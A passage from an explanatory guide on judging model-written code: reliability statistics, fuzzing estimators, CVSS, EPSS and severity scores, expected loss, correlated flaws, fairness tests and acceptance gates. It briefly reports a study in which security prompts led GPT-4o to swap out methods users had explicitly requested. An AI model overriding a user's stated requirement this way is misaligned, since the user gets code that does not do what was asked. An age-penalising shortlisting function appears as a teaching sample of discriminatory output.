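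Zhao calls these two activities debug testing and acceptance testing. Debug testing looks for faults to fix, and the number it finds is weak evidence about the pfd. He cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. He calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

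Testers can still concentrate on suspicious inputs if they correct for the oversampling afterwards. If half the tests contain an emoji but only 2% of real messages do, each failure on an emoji message should count as 0.02/0.5 = 1/25 of a failure.

The 3/n limit also holds only if the oracle, the person or program that checks the outputs, judges every one correctly. If the oracle detects only 60% of failures, the limit rises to 3/(0.6n), so 300 tests with no detected failures support an upper limit of 1.7% on the failure rate, rather than 1%.

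### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian assessor gives each possible pfd a probability before testing and updates it afterwards. Take a program that is equally likely to be fault-free or to have a pfd of 0.001. After n clean tests,

$$P(\text{fault-free}\mid n\text{ passes})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.999^n}$$

A faulty program has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so passing them raises the probability that this program is fault-free to 0.73. The chance that the next input fails is then 0.27 × 0.001, or 0.00027. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the program is fault-free is 0.993.

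Both parts of the prior affect the answer:

| Prior chance of being fault-free | pfd if faulty | Fault-free after 1,000 clean tests | Fault-free after 5,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

In the last row, passing 1,000 tests provides almost no evidence that the program is correct, because a program that fails once in 10,000 inputs would usually pass them too. For a coding agent's patch, studies of how often passing patches turn out to be wrong suggest a prior of 0.75 to 0.9 for the first column. The second column is harder to fill in because those studies don't measure how often each wrong patch would fail in use.

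An assessor with no information might treat every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 300 clean tests, this prior also gives a 95% limit of 0.99%, but only an even chance that the next 300 inputs all succeed. It is an odd prior for code that already passes its functional tests, because it assigns a 50% chance that the program fails on more than half its inputs and no chance that it is fault-free.

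### Taking the worst prior

Few assessors could defend a full prior distribution over the probability of failure on demand (pfd). With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they make only a few commitments, and the analysis uses the prior that fits those commitments and gives the claim the least support. In the basic version, reviewed in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the assessor states a confidence θ that the pfd is no higher than ε, a strict engineering goal. The test results must then support the claim that the pfd is no higher than a looser limit b.

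Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001, and the claim is that it is at most 0.001. The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.0001, because among the programs that meet the goal, those are the least likely to pass the tests. It puts the other 10% just above 0.001, because among the programs that violate the claim, those are the most likely to pass. After n clean tests, confidence in the claim is therefore at least

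$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Confidence in the claim reaches 95% after about 830 passed tests. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence in the goal needs about 3,300, slightly more than the 3,000 in the classical calculation. If the goal is no stricter than the claim, the worst prior puts all its probability on failure rates at or just above 0.001, and no number of passed tests raises the confidence. The method therefore helps only an assessor who already has some evidence that the program is more reliable than the claim requires.

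The worst prior also depends on the claim. Suppose the same assessor has seen 1,000 tests pass and wants to know the chance that the next 1,000 inputs will all succeed. The worst prior now puts the doubtful 10% at a pfd of about 0.0008. A much worse program would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably get through the next 1,000 inputs. With that prior, the chance of success is 88%, the lowest value consistent with the assessor's commitment. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the general solution for this kind of claim and stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim can be optimistic for another.

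### Tests that depend on each other

Failures often come in clusters. A customer who uses one emoji tends to use several, so 300 consecutive messages from a few customers say less about the log function than 300 messages picked at random over a year. Salako and Zhao represent this with a second number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. A program with pfd x then passes n tests in a row with probability

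$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. With a pfd of 1% and λ = 0.9, the program has a 73% chance of passing 300 tests, compared with 5% if the tests were independent. It would take nearly 3,000 tests with λ = 0.9 to bring the chance of passing them all down to the same 5%.

A team can avoid most of this by drawing inputs at random from the whole archive and restarting the program before each one. These short tests won't reveal failures that build up over time, such as a log that fills the disk. To catch those, each test has to cover a whole session or a day of use.

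Even a slight doubt about whether failures are independent can change the conclusion. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 and a 10% chance to a pfd of 0.001. One percentage point of that 10% is for programs whose failures are completely clustered, so that each has a 99.9% chance of passing every test, however many there are. Confidence in the lower pfd rises to 98% after 5,000 clean tests, then falls to 38% after 50,000. A program with a pfd of 0.0001 should have failed about five times by then, so the perfect record starts to suggest clustering. If the program had failed five times, with successes in between, the assessor could rule out complete clustering and would be almost certain of the lower pfd.

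Salako and Zhao found in their conservative analysis that passing tests can eventually reduce confidence in the software, and that in some scenarios a few failures support a stronger claim than none. The loss of confidence is smaller if the assessor also gives some probability to the program being fault-free, since a fault-free program passes any number of tests.

### After one failure

A failure usually makes the claim much weaker. With one failure in n tests, the classical 95% limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. For 300 tests, the limit becomes 1.6%, and the team needs about 475 tests in total to get back to 1%. In the two-point example, one failure reduces the probability that the program is fault-free to zero.

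The conservative assessor with the 90% commitment is worse off. Because "at most 0.0001" includes zero, the worst prior can be one in which every program meeting the goal is fault-free. The failure rules out all of those programs, so the guaranteed confidence in the claim drops to zero. In Salako and Zhao's framework, the assessor can prevent this by also committing to a lowest believable pfd, such as the best that current technology can achieve.

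Most teams will fix the fault, which produces a different program. The 1.6% limit applies to the old program, so the count of clean tests starts again at zero.

### Estimating undiscovered behaviour in fuzzing

A fuzzer generates test inputs automatically, often by making random changes to existing files, and checks for crashes or other errors it can detect. It can run millions of tests. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares this to an ecologist sampling insects in a rain forest, where each input is an insect and each program behaviour, such as a particular path through the code, is a species. If many species have turned up only once, the survey has probably missed many more.

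The *discovery probability* is the chance that the next input shows a behaviour not seen before. The Good–Turing estimator divides f₁, the number of behaviours seen exactly once, by n, the number of inputs:

$$\hat{U}=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 12 behaviours appeared exactly once in 1,000,000 inputs, the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is 0.000012. If one of the million inputs, chosen at random, had come last, it would have shown a new behaviour only if no other input showed the same one. That is true of 12 of them. Independent inputs from a fixed source are equally likely to have come in any order, so the next input has about the same chance of showing a new behaviour.

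If the run has found no failures, the first failure will be a new behaviour, so the probability that the next input causes a failure can't be higher than the discovery probability. This requires the fuzzer to count a failure as a separate behaviour even when it happens on a path already seen in the run. Böhme does this by recording both the path and whether the program crashed.

In his example, the fuzzer AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, an image library, for a week and found no crashes. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.000007. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs and seen 95 paths exactly once, which lowers the estimate to 0.0000008. A researcher could reasonably stop there, because finding a new path would take about 1.3 million more inputs.

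For crashes alone, the 3/n limit can be tighter. After a million independent inputs without a crash, the 95% limit is 0.000003, a quarter of the Good–Turing estimate in the earlier example. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to keep fuzzing, since it indicates how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach.

The Good–Turing estimate, f₁/n, can also be far too high when each input counts as several behaviours. If the behaviours are blocks of code and the first input runs 23 of them, f₁/n is 23, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the inputs that run at least one block no other input runs. In 24-hour runs on eight programs, this reduced the median error in the discovery probability to about a fifth of Good–Turing's. But few new behaviours are bugs, so even the improved estimate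 overstated the chance of finding a bug. On four programs with known bugs, its average error was between 38 and 348 times the true value.

### Fuzzers that learn as they run

Lee and Böhme measured those errors with a fuzzer set to ignore what earlier inputs had found. Most popular fuzzers, including AFL as it normally runs, are "greybox" tools, which keep any input that reaches new code and generate more inputs from it. The inputs therefore no longer come from a fixed source, and the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the fuzzer gets closer to it. Researchers call the resulting error *adaptive bias*.

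Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk, so an engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer. This is less favourable than the result in *STADS*, where Böhme reported reasonably low bias for AFL despite its adaptive sampling.

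The 2021 study also proposed corrected estimators, and Lee and Böhme tested two of them on the same eight programs. The first uses only the data collected since the fuzzer last kept a new input, and it was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The second makes a separate estimate for each input the fuzzer has kept and then combines them. It was too high by a factor of about 70 on average, or about 30 when it counted inputs instead of blocks. The second is safer for deciding whether to stop fuzzing, because an overestimate only wastes computing time.

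A team can avoid the bias more simply by letting the fuzzer adapt for any length of time, then freezing its collection of inputs and generating a fresh, independent batch from it. Both the 3/n bound and the Good–Turing estimate apply to this batch, provided the team counts only the behaviours seen in it.

### How far the bounds reach

A fuzzer's inputs are mostly damaged files that no customer would send, so a figure of 0.000012 per generated input isn't a pfd. Böhme notes that the claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. In a companion paper, *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), he adds that they cover only failures that the fuzzer's checks can recognise. In the log function, for example, a message with a line break runs exactly the same code as any other message and doesn't crash, so a fuzzer that records paths and crashes could run forever without registering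 the forged entry as new.

**Changes in use.** A bound on the pfd can still be useful after a modest change in the operational profile. If no input becomes more than five times as common as it was in testing, the pfd can't rise more than fivefold, so a limit of 1% becomes at worst 5%. But an attacker can repeatedly send an input that made up only one in a million during testing, and by the same rule the pfd could then rise as much as a millionfold. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate argument that a reliability claim can't replace.

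The 3/n bound limits the total share of real use on which the program fails, and does not predict the result on any particular untested input. It therefore holds despite an old objection to drawing conclusions from tests, which Böhme cites from Rushby (1992): engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas software can behave completely differently on two similar inputs. A program can meet the bound and still fail on one input in a billion, so Rushby's objection remains serious when someone is searching for that input.

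**Changes in the program.** A one-character edit can make a program fail on every input, so a revised program needs its own tests. These should be new, because if the model saw the 300 test messages and revised its code until it passed them, they are no longer a random sample for that code. Salako and Zhao review several methods for carrying over evidence from the old version when an assessor has good reason to think the new one is no worse. That assumption might be reasonable for a small edit that a person has read, but it would be hard to justify for a function that the model has rewritten from scratch.

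Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no failures, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. At one test per second, 3 billion tests would take 95 years. Tests of a short function might run at 1,000 per second and finish in 35 days, but all 3 billion outputs would still have to be checked. Checking that the program didn't crash is feasible at that scale, but checking that each answer is right is much harder.

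Proving a program correct for some inputs can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of the inputs it receives in use. The paper's tool, DiSE, proves with a single query to a logic solver that the program handles every smaller input correctly, then tests only the rest. If 300 passing tests limit the failure rate on those remaining inputs to 1%, the overall limit is 0.0057 × 0.01, or 0.000057. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 tests to support the same limit.

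In experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, DiSE needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. Its guarantee also holds whenever the user stops, whereas the 3/n calculation's guarantee doesn't hold if a tester keeps extending the run until the results look good. The current version handles only deterministic programs with bounded whole-number inputs, so it couldn't analyse a function that logs text.

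### Use on model-written code

Few, if any, published studies appear to apply these methods to individual model-written programs. The closest work assesses the model itself. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how reliably a model completes a given mix of tasks, and mentions failed test cases as one possible definition of failure for code. Lacking real usage data, it simulated the operational profiles from benchmarks. It reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so the model's estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies similar methods to workflows that combine several AI agents, and estimates each agent's probability of failure on demand for different types of task.

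None of that work gives a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for a model-written program. Comparing several samples measures the programs themselves, but the resulting incoherence gives only a lower bound on error, and deciding whether to accept a program requires an upper bound.

The same mathematics applies to generated code, but there are practical obstacles. New software has no record of real use to sample from, and many tasks have no automatic way to check an answer. Both problems are smaller when a generated function replaces an existing one. A team could draw 3,000 random messages from its archive, run the new log function on each, and check that the log file gains exactly one entry with the right text each time. If all 3,000 pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the function's pfd is 0.1% for messages like those in the archive.

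## Weighing severity and harm to decide whether to accept the code

To decide whether to accept a program, a team needs to know how much damage a failure or an attack would do as well as how likely it is. A log function that mishandles one message in a thousand may be good enough for a small shop, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in software that controls an infusion pump. Published severity scores, the obvious source for security flaws, measure something narrower than most people expect.

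### What a CVSS score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer security incident response teams, publishes it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, starts with the Base metrics. Some of these describe how hard the attack is:

- whether the attacker can reach the program over a network or has to touch the machine
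- whether the attacker has to get round a built-in defence
- whether the attack works only under certain conditions, such as winning a race between two processes
- what access rights the attacker needs beforehand
- whether another person has to do something, such as open a file

The rest describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable program and then in any other affected system.

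If strangers can send messages to the log function over the internet, an analyst would give the flaw the worst rating on every question about how hard it is to exploit, because the attacker needs no account and no help, and the forged entry appears every time. The attack damages the log's integrity. If another program issues refunds based on log entries, the analyst would also record damage to that second system.

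Two other groups of metrics can change the score. Threat metrics lower it if, for example, nobody has published an exploit or reported an attack. Environmental metrics adapt it to one organisation, so a company that reads its log only when debugging could rate the damage lower. If nobody fills these in, the calculation uses worst-case values for both. FIRST therefore asks people to label each score with the metrics behind it, from CVSS-B for Base metrics alone to CVSS-BTE for all three groups. A fourth group, the Supplemental metrics, adds context without affecting the score.

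Most published scores are CVSS-B, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes as system-agnostic, worst-case severity. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page says that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The score omits the number of customers affected, the money lost, legal requirements and threats to life or property, which FIRST's specification leaves for each organisation to weigh separately.

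CVSS scores are also a problem for generated code because they assume that the flaw exists. A reviewer who thinks a program has a 25% chance of a flaw can't multiply 0.25 by a severity of 8 to get a risk of 2. According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on exploit prediction, the CVSS equation approximates the rank order of flaws by severity. An 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

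### Why EPSS can't score new code

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) provides one of the missing probabilities. For each flaw with a published CVE number (an identifier in the public list of known vulnerabilities), it estimates the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model updates these estimates daily using information such as the vendor, the type of weakness, whether exploit code is available and how much people are discussing the flaw. A volunteer group formed at FIRST in early 2020 builds EPSS, and *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reported that the group had 170 members.

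Because EPSS scores are probabilities, a team can combine them. If a server has 50 published flaws, each with a score of 0.01, and attempts to exploit them are independent, the chance that someone tries to exploit at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. FIRST points out that CVSS scores can't be combined.

A flaw that a model has just introduced has no CVE number, public exploit or public discussion, so EPSS lacks the data to score it. The first version of EPSS could run in a spreadsheet, but later versions use hundreds of variables and have no offline calculator. FIRST says people have asked it to score flaws without CVE numbers, and it invites others who want this to get in touch. An analyst at CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, thinks EPSS helps some organisations decide which patches to install first, provided the patches correspond to CVE numbers.

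EPSS can still help assess the libraries that a generated program imports. If the program uses an old version of a library with published flaws, those flaws have EPSS scores even though the new code doesn't.

Even then, the score isn't the chance of a loss. It covers attempts against any system in the world, according to *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, a guide from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. An attempt may fail or target somebody else's server. The score also covers only 30 days. A steady 1% chance per 30 days is about 11.5% over a year, so a team that mixes monthly and yearly figures can be wrong by a factor of ten.

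A team has to make its own estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit its new code. It can ask whether outsiders can reach the function, what they would gain, and how often attackers have tried something similar on its other systems. The answers will be rough, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

### Severity scores for generated code

Researchers who compare models or prompts often want one number for the severity of everything a scanner found. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues proposed one, the Normalized Security Risk Score (NSRS), in their study of code from real ChatGPT conversations. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, gave 1,126 of those users' requests to five newer models under four different prompts and scanned the code with OpenGrep, a static analyser. They assigned each finding a weight w of 5, 3 or 1 for high, medium or low severity,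 then divided the total by the number of findings n:

$$\text{NSRS}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}{n}$$

The reported scores range from 1.57 to 2.28, with lower scores described as safer. But the score is an average severity per flaw, so it can fall when a program gets worse. A program with one command injection scores 5. If the model adds four minor flaws that score 1 each, the average falls to (5 + 4)/5, or 1.8. If a developer then repairs only the minor flaws, it goes back up to 5.

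The same thing can happen when comparing models. Suppose one model writes 1,000 programs containing 10 high-severity flaws and no others, which gives an NSRS of 5. A second model's 1,000 programs contain 100 high-severity flaws and 900 low-severity ones, which gives an NSRS of 1.4. The second model looks much safer, although it produced ten times as many high-severity flaws. Dividing by the number of programs instead gives 0.05 for the first model and 1.4 for the second, which ranks them correctly. It also gives a model credit for programs without findings, which NSRS ignores.

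The study's best-performing prompt included a list of the flaws OpenGrep had found in the original code, and most of the models got their lowest NSRS with it. This may well reflect a real improvement, but the average isn't enough to confirm it without the number of findings behind each score. The scores also came from OpenGrep, so any flaw it can't recognise was missing from both the list and the scores.

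When weighting severity, Khanmohammadi and colleagues put denial of service in the lowest category and path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted directory, in the highest. For an emergency call centre, an attack that stops the service could easily be worse. Published weights make comparisons repeatable, but a team deciding about its own program should replace them with its own estimates of damage.

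Another approach is to add up the flaws' CVSS scores. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three office scripts, one to collect prices from a website, one to send template emails and one to sort files. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts, and the researchers scored the flaws with CVSS 3.1. The three models' totals differed by less than 10%, and the paper concludes that the risk depends on the task rather than the model.

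The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the researchers told Claude Code to list at most five flaws per script. It listed five for each of the nine scripts, or 45 in total. It could not have listed more for a script with 20 flaws than for a script with five, so the limit partly explains the similar totals. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 17 types of flaw, nine of which appeared in all three models' code. That overlap is more interesting, though it comes from one script per model and task and from a single AI reviewer.

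Adding CVSS scores would be a mistake even without the cap, because the scores rank flaws by severity and don't measure the amount of damage. Ten trivial flaws with scores of 2 add up to 20, while two critical ones with scores of 9 add up to only 18. A sum is still less misleading than the NSRS, because adding a flaw can never lower it.

**Shifts between severity levels.** A count of vulnerable programs avoids these problems but ignores severity. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) show how much such a count can miss. They gave 424 Python tasks that invite insecure code to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. All the main prompts asked for clean, well-structured code, and the later ones added security instructions. The last told the model to assume that malicious users might reach the program. The researchers then scanned the generated code with Bandit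 and CodeQL.

| GPT-4o | Structured prompt | Prompt that assumes attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with any finding | 76.3% | 72.0% |
| High-severity share of findings | 20.8% | 13.6% |
| Medium-severity share | 47.1% | 43.0% |
| Low-severity share | 32.0% | 43.5% |

The share of programs with a finding barely changed, but the findings became less severe. Average severity, using the NSRS weights, fell 13%, from 2.77 to 2.41. Part of this drop seems to come from GPT-4o avoiding functions that run text as code. Code injection (CWE-94) fell from 10.1% of findings to 4.1%. But operating-system command injection (CWE-78), which can let an attacker take over the machine, rose from 43.9% to 49.7%.

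These percentages are shares of the findings, so they have the same weakness as the NSRS. If the number of findings had risen by half and all the extra ones were of low or medium severity, the high-severity share would have fallen by about this much even though the number of high-severity findings hadn't changed. That seems unlikely here, because slightly fewer programs had any finding, but the percentages don't rule it out.

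Llama's results showed the opposite pattern. The share of its programs with a finding fell from 75% to 65%, but the share of its findings that were high-severity rose from 21.2% to 24.4%. Llama failed to produce usable code for 51 tasks under the first prompt and 150 under the last, so the two sets of programs cover different tasks. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may respond differently.

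Urmi and colleagues also checked 15 tasks by hand and found that the security instructions often made GPT-4o replace something the user had explicitly asked for. This happened on three tasks under the first prompt and nine under the last. Usually the replacement was a safer way to do the same job, which many users would welcome. But a user who needed the original method would have received code that didn't meet the request, even though it scored better for security.

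### Calculating the expected loss

A team that wants to compare risk with the cost of reducing it needs an amount, and expected loss provides one:

$$\text{expected loss}=P(\text{flaw})\times P(\text{exploited in a year}\mid\text{flaw})\times\text{loss if exploited}$$

The table applies this to two programs. The figures are invented, except the 0.25 for program A, which matches the chance of a flaw after a clean scan in the earlier example. The review costs €300 and catches 80% of flaws, and the calculation leaves out the cost of repairs.

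| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance of exploitation in a year, if flawed | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Loss if exploited | €50,000 | €400,000 |
| Expected loss in a year | €250 | €2,000 |
| Loss a review would avoid | €200 | €1,600 |
| Avoided loss minus the cost of the review | −€100 | +€1,300 |

Program A is five times as likely as program B to have a flaw, but only B is worth reviewing. A team that started with the programs most likely to have a flaw would spend its money reviewing A first.

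A review is worth its cost when the expected loss is more than €300/0.8, or €375. For program A, the chance of exploitation would have to be above 3%, instead of the assumed 2%. Few people can estimate that chance well enough to tell 2% from 3%, so the decision about A is close. A mistake wouldn't cost much, though. If the true chance is 4%, skipping the review loses the team €100 on average. For program B, the review is still worthwhile if the chance of exploitation is 2% instead of 10%.

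The answer can also depend on the time period, because the team pays for the review once but the flaw remains for as long as the program is in use. Over three years, program A's expected loss is about €750, and a review that avoids €600 of it justifies its €300 cost. One-year figures therefore suit only code that the team expects to replace within a year or so.

The company can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to accept a program. Suppose program B saves €1,500 a year compared with doing the job by hand. Accepting it without a review gives an expected result of −€500 for the first year, so the company would do better to reject it. With a review, the expected gain is €800, which is the €1,500 saving minus the €300 fee and the remaining €400 of expected loss.

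The same calculation works for ordinary failures if the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the number of uses replace the first two factors. If a program handles 10,000 messages a year, fails on at most 0.1% of them and each failure costs €5 to put right, the expected cost is at most €50 a year. The company can probably accept that without more testing, unless a failure could do much worse than lose a message.

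Expected loss has one serious defect as a guide to decisions, which is that it doesn't account for whether an organization could survive the loss. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €10 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of €10,000. A large bank might consider the two equal, but a small company would barely notice losing €10,000 and would go out of business if it lost €10 million.

### When the same flaw is in many programs

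The difference between frequent small losses and rare huge ones matters most when a company accepts many programs from the same model. Suppose it accepts 20 programs like B. Their total expected loss is 20 × €2,000, or €40,000 a year, whether or not their flaws are related. But the possible outcomes are very different:

| | Unrelated flaws | One shared flaw, exploited everywhere at once |
|---|---|---|
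| Expected loss in a year | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Chance of any loss | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Typical size of the loss | €400,000 | €8,000,000 |

In the first case, each program has its own 0.5% chance of a costly attack, and an attack usually affects only one program. In the second case, the model made the same mistake in either all 20 programs or none, and an attacker who finds it can use it on all of them.

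Real code is somewhere between these extremes. If N programs each have a flaw with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the number of flawed programs has a mean of Np and a variance of

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

If each of 100 programs has a probability p = 0.05 of being flawed, the mean number of flawed programs is 5. The standard deviation is 2.2 if the flaws are independent and 12.1 if the correlation between them is 0.3. With that correlation, a company that plans for about five flawed programs could easily have 20 or more.

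There is good reason to expect some correlation. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could predict the hidden flaws in a web application from its visible features and the name of the model that wrote it. They had six models generate applications, scanned the code with CodeQL and Semgrep, and tabulated for each model which warnings went with which features. In Claude 4.5 Opus's applications, for example, saving a new record to a database tended to go with SQL injection, in which outside input changes a database command. They then used each model's table to predict the warnings in new applications, without using those applications' code.

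The predictions still worked when the new applications belonged to a category, such as online shops, that the researchers had left out when building the table. In the best of these results, the table correctly predicted at least one warning for about 86% of applications. That figure is easy to over-interpret because the table predicted several warnings per application, one correct prediction was enough to count, and the scanners' warnings include false alarms. Kordonsky and colleagues say that a correct prediction doesn't prove that anyone could break into the application. Still, the models' mistakes would be much harder to predict if they were unrelated each time.

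Mistakes that a model repeats affect the chance of exploitation as well as the number of flawed programs. An attacker who knows which model a company uses can generate similar applications, find the usual mistakes and try to exploit them on the company's website. The more organisations use the model, the more the attacker gains from doing this. An estimate of the chance of exploitation may therefore be too low if it is based on how often people attacked the company's older, hand-written software.

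Shared flaws also make some reviews far more valuable. In the extreme case of 20 programs with one shared flaw, a single €300 review has an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If the team then repairs every copy, it avoids an expected €32,000 a year, compared with €1,600 if the flaws were unrelated. A reviewer who finds forgeable entries in one logging function should therefore search for the same pattern in all the model's other code before reviewing an unrelated program.

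A company can also reduce the correlation by using different models for different programs. The overlapping flaws that Kahn and Hastings found suggest that this would help less than expected, and the company would have to learn each model's weaknesses. Using different models would add little if the company already handles logging through one well-reviewed library function.

### Harm without an attacker

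Some harmful code has no flaw that an attacker could use. A manager asks for a function that shortlists job applicants who are likely to stay for many years, and the model returns this:

```python
def shortlist(years, age):
    score = 10 * years
    if age > 55:
        score -= 20
    return score >= 50
```

A function that shortlists job applicants adds points for experience and deducts points for age. It passes a test in which a 30-year-old with eight years of experience is shortlisted and a 30-year-old with two years isn't. The function does harm without being attacked, so a security scanner won't flag it and CVSS can't rate it.

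The direct way to test for this is to run the function on pairs of applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as age, sex or ethnicity. If a tester runs it on ten applicants with one to ten years of experience, giving each an age of 40 and then 60, the decision changes only for the two with five and six years. The others have either enough experience to qualify despite the deduction or too little to qualify at any age. A tester who tried only one very strong applicant and one very weak one would see no difference. The scores before the final cut-off differ in all ten pairs, so it is better to compare scores whenever the code makes them available.

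For a single function, this test measures the share of pairs in which the decision changes, here 20%. It can also measure a model by the share of its passing functions that change the decision in at least one pair. This works like the conditional vulnerability rate, with a fairness test as the second oracle. The model's measured share is a minimum, because a function can discriminate on an attribute or a combination of values that nobody tried.

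Paired tests can also miss discrimination through another variable. If the function used the year of graduation instead of age, changing the age alone would have no effect, but older applicants would still do worse. Testers can find this by comparing outcomes for whole groups. If experience is spread evenly from one to ten years in both age groups, the function above shortlists 60% of the younger applicants and 40% of the older ones, a ratio of 0.67. A long-standing rule of thumb in US employment testing treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Unlike the paired test, a group comparison can't show the cause, because the groups may differ in some way that is relevant to the job. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look at the code.

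It can be correct for a program to give different results for people with different attributes. For example, a function that calculates a drug dose may need to use the patient's age. Before testing, someone has to decide which attributes are allowed to affect the result and why. That decision depends on the law and the program's purpose, and the functional tests won't contain it.

To put this harm on the same scale as the others, a team can leave out the probability of exploitation, since the function discriminates whenever someone uses it as intended. If 1,000 people over 55 apply each year, with the same spread of experience, it would wrongly reject 200 of them. This harm is harder to express in money. The company might lose little if few of the 200 ever learn why they were rejected, while the applicants together lose a great deal. A team that counted only the company's costs in its expected-loss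 calculation would accept this function. The calculation should include the losses of the people affected, and when nobody can agree on an amount, it is better to report the 200 wrongful rejections separately.

This kind of test doesn't help when the harm comes from the program's purpose, as with the log function on a former partner's phone, so someone has to examine the request itself.

### One score, several scores or a gate

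A team with many programs to review has to rank them, and a single score lets it do that. Scoring also forces people to state how they weigh one risk against another. If a company says that a forged log entry costs €2,000 and an hour of downtime costs €5,000, others can challenge those numbers. People who compare risks informally still make such trade-offs, but nobody else can check them.

A single score also lets strength in one area make up for something unacceptable in another. Suppose a team gives security a weight of 0.5, reliability 0.3 and fairness 0.2, and scores each from 0 to 1. The shortlisting function could score 1 for security and reliability and 0 for fairness, for a total of 0.80. A function that scores 0.75 on all three would total 0.75 and rank lower. The team could increase the weight for fairness, but unless fairness gets all the weight, a program that scores zero on it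 can still beat some mediocre alternative.

Separate scores avoid this and keep more of the evidence. In Urmi and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, the number of vulnerable programs, the severity of the findings and the faithfulness to the request changed by different amounts, and faithfulness got worse. Averaging the three would hide this. The estimates behind the scores also differ in quality. A failure rate may come from 3,000 random tests, while a chance of exploitation may come from one person's guess. Multiplying them produces a number that is as weak as the guess, even though it looks as solid as the failure rate.

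Somebody still has to choose when separate scores show that one program is more secure and another more reliable. A person can look at all the figures and decide between two or three candidates, but a team needs a rule to choose among thousands.

A gate is a rule that rejects any program that fails some condition, whatever its other scores. It suits outcomes that no benefit could justify, such as letting a stranger run commands on a hospital's server. It is also easy to explain and hard to argue against when a deadline is close.

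A gate acts on what a detector reports, so the detector's errors become errors in the gate's decisions. A gate that uses a scanner with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80 rejects one in five clean programs and lets through two in five vulnerable ones. People who see good code rejected every day soon look for ways around the gate. A gate also doesn't distinguish between programs on the same side of its threshold. If the limit on the failure rate is 1%, it treats a program at 0.9% exactly like one at 0.001%.

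A workable condition for accepting code refers to something a team can observe, such as "no exploit in this test suite succeeds" or "no outside text reaches a shell command". "No chance of a break-in" isn't workable, because no test can bring the probability to zero. The exploit condition has few false alarms, so a team might reject a program at once for failing it. The shell command condition is stricter, so a team might send a program that fails it to a reviewer.

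Most teams would probably do best with a few gates for intolerable outcomes, followed by expected loss to decide how much review the remaining programs get. The number of gates should stay small because each one adds false rejections. Five independent gates that each reject 5% of good programs would together reject about 23% of them. The separate estimates should stay on record, because a later change may affect only one of them. If the company moves an internal tool onto the public internet, for example, the chance of exploitation rises, and the team can recalculate the expected loss without assessing the code again.

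### Thresholds in standards and law

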